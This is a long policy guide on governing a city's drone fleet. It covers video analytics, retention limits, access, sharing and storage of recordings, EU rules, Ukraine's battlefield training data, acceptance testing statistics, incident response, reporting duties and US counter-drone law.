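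One strong argument for letting police drones read license plates is that stolen vehicles are the most common reason for drone flights in San Francisco. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that plate reading takes very little software to add, and says that Flock Safety quietly turned its drones into plate readers last year. A software update could therefore add plate reading to camera drones that a city has already approved.

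Leaving detection off during the flight gives limited protection, because anyone who has the video can analyse it afterwards. WIRED did this with the leaked recordings, and its software found hundreds of people and vehicles in 20 flights, including 34 people in a single frame.

The city should approve a written list of what the software may detect, and require a new decision before anyone adds to it. The reviewer should look for alerts of a type not on the list, and for plate or face searches that nobody can connect to a case.

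### How long to keep recordings

Under San Francisco's rules, police must delete video with no value as evidence within 30 days, though a captain can extend this for an open criminal investigation. The draft order requires video relevant to a criminal, civil or administrative matter to be kept for at least two years.

For the city's fleet, the size of the archive is easy to calculate:

hours held = drones × hours recorded per drone per day × days kept

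If all 20 drones record for three hours a day, the city holds 1,800 hours of recordings after 30 days. If it keeps everything for a year, it holds 21,900 hours, so a thief who copied the whole archive would get about twelve times as much as after 30 days.

A small exception to a deletion rule can account for most of the stored video. If the city kept 5% of its video for two years as evidence and deleted the rest after 30 days, it would hold 2,190 hours of evidence and 1,710 hours of ordinary video. The Public Defender's Office therefore has good reason to ask that officers name the investigation, explain how the footage relates to it and regularly review the decision to keep the footage.

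The ABA Journal describes a 2021 leak of police helicopter video, much of it date-stamped 2019. A 30-day retention limit would have left much less to steal. That limit would not have prevented the San Francisco leak, which exposed live video. At the rate the researchers recorded, someone who watched for all six months could have collected about 270 hours of colour video, however promptly the police deleted their own copies.

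Deleting everything quickly would also protect attackers. If the city discovers in December that someone began sending its drones false orders in June, investigators will need the June records. Flight logs are far more useful for this than most video. They also take up less space: at the sizes in the earlier example, two years of logs would be smaller than one day of video. Logs are sensitive too, so the city should seal older ones and require two people to approve opening them.

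Images can help investigators check a drone's recorded position, so the city could automatically keep the images from any flight that sets off a security alarm. For other flights, it could delete the images and keep only their digital fingerprints. The city could then check whether a copy that turns up later is genuine, without having stored what the image shows.

These limits would suit the city, unless local law requires longer:

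| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency video with no value as evidence | 30 days | Leaves time for complaints and late crime reports |
| Emergency video in an open case | Until the case ends, with a review every six months | Prosecutors and defence lawyers may need it |
| Photographs of pylons | Five years | Engineers can compare damage over time, and few of the pictures show people |
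| Images from a flight with a security alarm | One year | Investigators can compare them with the flight log |
| Flight logs | Two years, sealed after 90 days | An attack may come to light late |
| Records of who viewed or copied footage | Two years | Misuse may come to light late |

A written retention limit does not prove that recordings are deleted on time. San Francisco's police oversight agency once audited recordings of political events, which the police could keep for two years, and found files from 2003 anti-war demonstrations. The police reply that they store drone footage on far more advanced technology than those old files. The city's reviewer can test this claim by choosing 20 flights past their limit and trying to open the video.

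### Who may search the archive

If every officer can search the archive, a detective can check a lead in minutes, but an officer can also look up a former partner out of curiosity. Restricting searches to a few trained staff prevents most casual misuse but slows urgent work. A reasonable compromise is to let officers open video from their own cases and require a supervisor's approval for searches across many flights.

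San Francisco's oversight agency wanted explicit rules on who could view or share drone footage. The police department declined, saying that its programme manager controls access and that the storage service keeps robust records of who opens each file, but those records deter misuse only if someone reviews them.

In May 2026, staff auditing the department's plate-reader database found 299 searches that a regional intelligence centre had made for federal or out-of-state agencies over about a year. Zhou (2026) reports in *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* that the police then ended access to the database. The audit was useful, but some of the searches were already many months old. The city should check a sample of searches every month for missing case numbers and repeated searches for one person or address.

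### Who receives copies

Suspects cross city boundaries, so police have good reasons to share video with neighbouring forces. The draft San Francisco order let the programme manager share footage with relevant partner agencies under existing laws and agreements. The Public Defender's Office objects that a 30-day retention limit means little if the recipient can keep the video for years. It wants every transfer to have a documented purpose and to bind the recipient to equivalent limits.

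Those conditions would work for a neighbouring police force, but a city contract may not protect footage from a court order. One San Francisco commissioner worried about requests from what he called a "hostile federal government". The only reliable protection against such requests is to have already deleted the footage or never recorded it. The same is true of data that the manufacturer receives.

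The city can share live video through a link that requires a code and expires when the incident ends. Skydio, which makes San Francisco's drones, offers both settings, but the leaked link had no code and was set to last a year. If links are supposed to expire when incidents end, an active link to a closed incident is a sign of misuse or carelessness, and software can search for such links every night.

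Journalists and residents may also ask for copies. In 2021, the journalist Arturo Castañares requested a month of drone video from Chula Vista, which argued that it could withhold all the footage as investigatory records. In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), the California Court of Appeal disagreed. The law firm Best Best & Krieger explains that whether footage is exempt depends on its purpose.

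Police can withhold video that belongs to an investigation file, and may be able to withhold video from a flight made to find out whether someone had broken the law. The investigation exemption does not cover video from a flight made only to see what help was needed, such as at a breakdown. The city could still use a more general exemption for that video, as another law firm, Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, points out. California's Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024 and again in 2025, according to *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case* (McNabb, 2025).

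Case-by-case review is fair but takes a lot of staff time. If a city with 1,800 hours of video received a similar request, one person would need 225 eight-hour days just to watch the footage. Recording less would reduce that work, and labelling each flight's purpose at launch would make the review easier. Releasing video can also harm the people in it, so published flight logs are often a better way to inform the public. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* cites Montgomery County, Maryland, whose police publish live statistics on calls and response times. The city could do the same and give locations by block instead of by address.

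### Where to store the recordings

The city can keep its archive on its own servers or pay a commercial service to store it. Using its own servers avoids giving another company access to the archive, but a small department may struggle to maintain them. A commercial service usually has more security staff and keeps better records of who has accessed the footage. It also holds many cities' footage in one place, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

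The city could encrypt its files with a key that the service does not hold. The service could then store the video but not analyse it, so the city would have to run its detection software elsewhere. This works well for old evidence, which people seldom open. Wherever the main archive is, the reviewer should look for copies elsewhere, such as on laptops, in messaging apps or on memory cards that nobody erased after the upload.

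### How European law treats the same flights

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the city's inspections if someone could identify a person in the pictures. A separate directive applies when police process personal data to investigate crime, so the rules may change when a drone leaves a pylon to follow a suspect. Both laws require the city to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and to limit how much it collects and how long it keeps the data, but neither sets a number of days.

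Under the GDPR, the city must normally tell people about the filming, and must assess the risks beforehand if it systematically monitors public places on a large scale. It must also report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. The police directive requires automated systems to record who consulted or disclosed data, when and why. Much of what San Francisco's critics request is therefore already law in Europe, although police may not comply with it.

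France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has applied these rules strictly. In May 2020, it ordered Paris police to stop using drones to monitor compliance with the pandemic lockdown. The police said the drones flew too high to identify anyone and stored nothing. The court replied that the drones could fly lower and zoom in, so the police were processing personal data without the necessary legal authority. By December, the police had added software that blurred people in video of demonstrations. The court ruled against them again because the drones still captured clear images before the blurring.

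A French law of 2022 then authorised police drones, but banned facial recognition on them and let police keep most recordings for only seven days. Under that limit, the city's fleet would hold 420 hours of video. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in a few cases such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

American courts have mostly asked whether police needed a warrant to look. European law also requires a justification for each later use of a recording. This approach suits drones better because much of the harm can come after the flight.

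### Battlefield recordings as training data

Unlike a city, an army records real combat, and it has a reason to keep that footage because it can train recognition software. On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's government adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets companies and allied governments train their software on its battlefield data. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, the defence ministry says partners get realistic data and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner.

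The platform, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the DELTA system, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says software trained on these frames detects 70% of enemy targets, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on aerial targets. Ukraine built it with the American company Palantir, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

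Ukraine lets companies train their software on the data without direct access to the databases. Copies would let companies work faster and check the labels themselves, but the resolution expressly forbids access that would let a company extract, copy or pass on the content, as the law firm Asters explains in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Companies must have no ties to Russia and be under no sanctions. Each agreement has to state where and for how long the company may use the software, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and who is liable for a breach. Foreign defence authorities need a treaty or a separate agreement, and the ministry needs an export permit to send the resulting products abroad.

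These are sensible terms, but they protect the recordings better than what the software learns from them. Ukraine can close a company's account, but it can't easily remove the data's influence from a model that has already been trained on it. Contracts should therefore also cover who may receive the model and how they may use it. Shared data can also spread errors. If someone has labelled a decoy as a real launcher, software from several companies may make the same mistake.

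On 24 August 2026, the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with an agreement. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, the British government describes a trial that combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic sensors to protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors". It says the technology could later protect airports, prisons and railways. Data from a war may therefore help monitor civilians in a country at peace. None of the terms Asters lists concerns the people in the recordings, so a government that joins should set its own limits on civilian use.

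The city may face a smaller version of this choice if its supplier asks for footage to improve the detection software. It could let the supplier train the software on photographs of insulators, using a city server, and withhold emergency video. The contract should also specify whether the supplier may sell the improved software to others, because the city cannot undo the training afterwards.

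## Testing the fleet and responding to an attack

Before the city accepts the fleet, it has to see the drones meet its requirements, such as refusing unsigned orders and landing without satellite navigation. Its staff also need to know what to do when an attack succeeds, and who else may lawfully jam or take over a drone above the city.

### Planning the acceptance test

The city and the supplier should agree on the pass criteria in writing before the first trial, because a supplier can explain away almost any failure afterwards. A useful criterion names a situation, a measurable result, and a number of trials. For example, a drone that loses satellite navigation and its command link together must stay within 20 metres of its approved route and land within two metres of a surveyed spot, in 60 trials out of 60. A criterion such as "handles jamming safely" is useless because no drone could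 fail it.

Published standards cover parts of the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has designed courses in which a pilot lines up a drone's camera with targets inside buckets. Any buyer can build a course and compare drones on it, but the courses measure handling and image quality, not resistance to attack. SORA, the European risk assessment, is more useful for deciding how much proof to demand. It accepts the operator's declaration for some safety measures, requires supporting evidence such as test results for others, and requires an independent party to confirm the claim for the most demanding. The city could require independent confirmation for its failsafes and accept a declaration for minor features.

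In the United States, the proposed Part 108 would require operators with a certificate to undergo validation testing, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The city may be able to use some trials for both purposes.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors in the software's logic, including rare cases such as all 20 drones losing navigation at once | Anything the model leaves out, such as gusts between buildings or a worn sensor |
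| Laboratory tests with the propellers off | Whether the real drone refuses unsigned orders and reacts to a false time or position | How the aircraft flies, or how its supervisor copes |
| Flights in a controlled area | Whether drones, links and supervisor work together in real weather | Rare failures, or problems peculiar to the city centre |
| Limited service over the city | Gaps in coverage, false alarms and the supervisor's workload | How the fleet copes with an attack, unless one happens |

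A simulator can run thousands of missions overnight, but the city should first compare it with some real flights. If a real drone drifts 18 metres in a minute without satellite positioning and the simulated one drifts five, the simulator's other results are probably too optimistic as well.

Under US law, a city generally cannot jam even its own drones during the controlled flights, and false satellite signals could mislead other aircraft. The researchers who spoofed the Hornet Mini worked on a military range at the government's invitation. A city can instead have an engineer switch off the drone's satellite receiver or give the flight computer false positions in software. These methods test how the aircraft responds to bad data but not whether its receiver would accept a false signal, so the supplier should provide chamber tests of the receiver.

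A city whose police have counter-drone equipment may have another way to test its fleet. The US interim rule on such equipment, the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, lets accredited police test it on drones that they own or whose operators have agreed to the test. The police must write a plan that covers the location, equipment, operators, safety controls and privacy measures, and must coordinate any radio transmissions with the FAA and the FCC. If the city offered its drones as targets, the police would get a realistic test and the city would learn how its fleet reacts to jamming.

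### What 60 successful trials prove

Suppose the drones pass all 60 trials of the double failure. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 60 trials, *p* is about 5%. The drones may be much better than that, but the trials do not prove it.

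The table assumes about 55 lost connections a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, and half an hour for each trial.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Flying time needed | Failed failsafes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 30 hours | Nearly three a year |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours | One every two years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours | One every 18 years |

Few cities will pay for 3,000 trials of one failsafe. A city can instead reduce the harm from a failure, for instance by routing drones away from crowds.

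One failure in 60 trials raises the plausible failure rate to about 8%. To support the original 5%, the city would need to set the number of trials at 93 beforehand and see no more than one failure. If the supplier may repeat the test until the drones pass, a poor fleet will eventually pass by chance. Drones that fail 5% of the time have a 4.6% chance of passing a 60-trial test, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The supplier should therefore report every attempt, including those it stopped early.

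The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty flights by one drone over the same field on a calm morning are closer to a single trial than to 60 independent ones. Three trials on each of the 20 drones, spread over several days and sites, would take the same flying time and provide much better evidence.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

The failure rate from the city's trials applies only to conditions like those tested, however many trials it runs. That is reasonable for wind or battery faults, because nobody chooses them to exploit the drone's weaknesses. An attacker looks for conditions in which the drone fails, so a fleet that passes 60 trials against one published spoofing method could fail every time against a variation of it. In the umbrella experiments, for example, a published alarm system rarely raised an alarm once the researchers had designed their pattern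 to evade it.

The city can hire independent engineers, show them the design, and give them two weeks to find a way in. This produces a list of weaknesses instead of a failure rate. If the engineers find nothing, the city learns only that this team couldn't get in within two weeks, but that is still more informative than another 60 trials of an old attack.

Testing the effects of attacks instead of their causes also helps. Many different attacks end with a wrong position, a dead link or a validly signed order that no supervisor gave. Testers can impose these effects directly, alone and in combination, and check that the drone stays inside its flight boundary. A failsafe that handles a wrong position should work whether the cause is a known spoofing method, a new one or a broken receiver. The tests will still miss any effect that nobody thought to include.

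### Repeating the test after an update

A software update can invalidate any of these results. After every update, the city should repeat the simulations and laboratory tests, since most of them can run automatically, and repeat the flight trials for the functions that changed.

US agencies follow a similar principle for counter-drone equipment that transmits radio signals. Under the Department of Homeland Security's rule, they must review a system again if a change could alter its capabilities, functions or radio characteristics, but not after minor updates. This saves a lot of work, but someone has to judge correctly which updates are minor. A supplier might describe a new alarm threshold as minor even though it changes when a drone abandons its mission. An engineer who does not work for the supplier should make that decision, and some trials, including the double failure, should follow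 every flight software update.

### What the fleet must log

Investigators can establish what happened only if the drones and ground stations record it. The logs should contain:

- every order, with its sender, its arrival time, whether its signature was valid, and what the drone did;
- the position according to each source separately (satellite, inertial sensors and camera), with any alarms;
- the strength of the command link and the time of the last authenticated message;
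- each failsafe, with its trigger and the moment it ended;
- the software version, settings and changes of key, but never the keys themselves;
- logins at the ground station, the supervisor's actions, and every update.

If a log contains only the position the flight computer chose, investigators can't tell whether the satellite receiver or the camera was wrong. Spoofing can also falsify the time, so each drone should log the seconds since it was switched on. Investigators can then put events in order even if the recorded times jump.

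### From the first alarm to the next flight

Suppose one of the city's drones turns towards the river, and software that compares the logs raises an alarm because the drone's log contains a correctly signed order that no ground station sent. The supervisor should be able to declare an incident immediately, because the drone could fly 600 metres during a one-minute phone call to get a manager's approval.

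To make the aircraft safe, the supervisor next orders it to the nearest surveyed landing spot. If it does not obey, the supervisor warns the police and air traffic control and gives them the drone's last reliable position. The other 19 drones may have the same weakness, so those in the air should land too, one after another at separate spots. Fire crews will have to go to emergencies without a drone for a while.

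The city should disconnect the ground station from the network only after the drones have landed. If staff disconnect it while the drones are flying, every drone that the station directs will lose its link and start its failsafe at the same moment. An exception is when an intruder is sending orders through the station, because waiting could be worse. The city should decide in advance who chooses whether to disconnect the station early.

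The disconnected computer should stay on until an investigator has copied its memory, because a restart can erase traces of the intruder. Staff then copy the drones' logs, compute a digital fingerprint of each copy, and record who has handled the equipment. They should not let the supplier install a fix until these steps are finished, even if it seems urgent, because the update may overwrite the evidence.

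Next, the city revokes the affected drone's keys and any keys that were on the suspect ground station, and creates new ones on a clean computer. An attacker with a copy of a key can still send orders to any drone that accepts it, even after the city deletes the key from the ground station, which is another reason to land the drones first.

The city also has to tell the people who use the fleet's data about the intrusion. If it began in June, engineers may need to check repairs they ordered, or decided not to order, since then. This step matters even more for an army, which can seldom stop flying to investigate. The army should flag every mark on the shared map that depends on data from the suspect drones until another source confirms it.

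Flights can resume when the city knows the cause, has corrected it, and has repeated the relevant acceptance tests. Someone other than the manager responsible for keeping the service running should sign the decision. If investigators never find the cause, the city could resume rural inspections with two drones and keep the rest grounded.

### Which authorities to notify

The deadlines start while the investigation is still going on, so the city should prepare its contact list and forms beforehand.

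| Rules | What the operator must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US small-drone rules (Part 107) | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone | 10 days, to the FAA |
| US accident rules | An accident that kills or seriously injures someone | Immediately, to the National Transportation Safety Board |
| EU aviation rules | Occurrences that endanger safety, with exceptions for some drones | 72 hours, to the national aviation authority |
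| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Most breaches of personal data | 72 hours, to the data protection authority |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incidents at covered organisations, including many electricity companies | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller report in 72, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team |

For drones that need no certificate or declaration, the EU aviation reporting duty covers only occurrences that kill or seriously injure someone or involve a crewed aircraft. A European operator should ask its national authority whether this limit applies to its approval. NIS2 may cover the electricity company but not the city, because each country decides whether to include local government.

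The American aviation rules have a more serious gap. If someone hijacks a drone and lands it undamaged, neither duty in the table applies, although the operator's FAA waiver may contain its own reporting conditions. Every state also has a law on notifying people about certain data breaches.

The reporting duty in the proposed Part 108 would close much of this gap. It would also cover unauthorised access to an operator's facilities, aircraft or loading areas, according to Crowell & Moring. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that operators might have to report every breach, even one with no connection to drone flights, and wants to limit the duty to incidents that affect the safety of operations (Beard, 2025, *U.S. Chamber calls on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements*). A report of a break-in at the payroll office is of little use to the FAA, but a narrow rule could also leave out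 early warnings such as a stolen ground-station login, which affects no flight until someone uses it.

The security requirements were still under discussion in September 2026, when the TSA invited drone companies to technical roundtables about them, according to DRONELIFE. Until a final rule takes effect, the city can voluntarily report such incidents to the FAA and CISA.

### Who may jam or take over a drone

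In the United States, private companies and residents may not jam, hijack or shoot down a drone, even over their own property. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists federal laws that also restricted the police. Intercepting a drone's signals may violate wiretapping law, taking control of it may violate computer crime law, and bringing it down may violate the law against destroying aircraft.

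Congress has exempted some agencies from these laws. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Defense and Energy already had counter-drone powers, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The interim rule that sets conditions on these new powers took effect on 1 July 2026.

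Under the Department of Homeland Security's text, officers who detect drones by intercepting their signals need a certificate from an online course, but those who use only radar, cameras or microphones do not. To jam, take over or destroy a drone, an officer needs a further certificate from the FBI's training centre in Alabama and an ordinary drone pilot's licence. Contractors may maintain the equipment but not use it against a drone.

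Before acting, the officer must have reason to believe that this particular drone currently poses a credible threat to people, critical infrastructure, a large event or a prison. The officer must use the least disruptive effective means, and must not act if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does. A superior can order an officer to hold back but cannot order one to act against their judgement. This is a valuable safeguard because a commander in an office may know less than the officer about what is under the drone.

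Police must normally notify federal agencies 30 days before such an operation and file a signed plan seven days before. They must also coordinate with the FAA, get the FCC's permission for any equipment that transmits, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating the equipment. A report is due within 48 hours. If human life is in imminent danger, officers with the right certificate and equipment can act first and send the notifications within two hours. An agency that knowingly skips federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. These powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them.

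Under the privacy limits, police may keep a drone's intercepted control signals for at most 180 days, with exceptions such as criminal investigations and lawsuits. They must delete other intercepted material as soon as practicable unless it is relevant to counter-drone work, law enforcement or national security. They may not use their counter-drone powers solely to monitor or disrupt a protest, and they must keep a record of each use for six years. Control signals can include video if the operator is steering by it, so police who monitor drone signals in a neighbourhood may briefly see what the city's own drones are filming.

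Few agencies can use the full powers yet. The FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) write for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, that a single training site creates an unnecessary bottleneck. Twenty-nine governors have asked for more training, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026).

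European countries set their own rules, which vary widely. C4ISRNet's *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reports that some governments are starting to give companies powers that used to belong to the military, and that the technology is maturing faster than the rules on who may use it. Energy companies fear attacks that would cut off heating in winter, which is a good reason to want faster protection than the police can offer. But a company that can jam drones near its substations could also bring down a fleet inspecting nearby power lines. The United States may also have to decide whether to give companies these powers, because its interim rule requires police to report how often they could not protect infrastructure whose owners had asked for help.

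### The danger to lawful fleets

A lawful drone under attack can look like a threat. The US rule lets officers consider signs such as entering restricted airspace, approaching a protected site, ignoring warnings and surveilling the site without authorisation. If interference pushed one of the city's inspection drones off course near a power station and cut its link, the drone might show all of these signs at once. An officer who then jammed it could disable its remaining navigation.

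In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin, *Our heads are exploding*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the border agency had fired a laser near El Paso without coordinating with the FAA, which briefly closed the city's airspace. The transportation secretary blamed a cartel drone, but an official told NPR that the target appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026).

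Two incidents are too few to give an error rate, but federal agencies that were supposed to be working together failed to recognise one another's aircraft, and a local police force may know even less about who is flying nearby. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) notes that most drone flights are legal and that authorities struggle to tell them from dangerous ones. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports the FBI director's statement that more than 700 drones were seized during the World Cup, but does not say how many of the operators meant harm.

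In November, five federal departments agreed on a common process for the FAA to assess the safety of counter-drone systems. The process should reduce the danger to airliners, but it will not help an officer identify whose drone is overhead.

Jamming can also affect drones that are not the target. US agencies check each transmitting system for interference before adding it to a list of authorised systems, but until the list has entries for a type of technology, the interim rule lets trained officers use unlisted systems of that type. Those officers still need the FCC's permission to transmit, and the temporary authorisation the FCC (2026) issued in July is for listed systems. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider four counter-drone decisions and argues that one departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's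 *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The outcome matters to a city that controls its drones over the mobile network.

The interim rule requires officers to make reasonable efforts to check that a target is not a known authorised aircraft. The city can make this check easier by giving local police and federal agencies its routes, the drones' Remote ID numbers and a phone number that its supervisor always answers. The city should ask infrastructure owners and police about permanent counter-drone posts, since a plan for a fixed site can last a year. It also needs to check for new no-fly areas before each flight, because the FAA (2026) has proposed letting owners of certain sites request them.

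If a counter-drone team brings down one of the city's aircraft, the city should respond as it would to any other attack, by landing the drones nearby and preserving their logs. The team must notify the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security immediately if it has interfered with a lawful drone, but the rule does not require it to call the drone's owner. Before its first flight, the city should get the police to agree to make that call.
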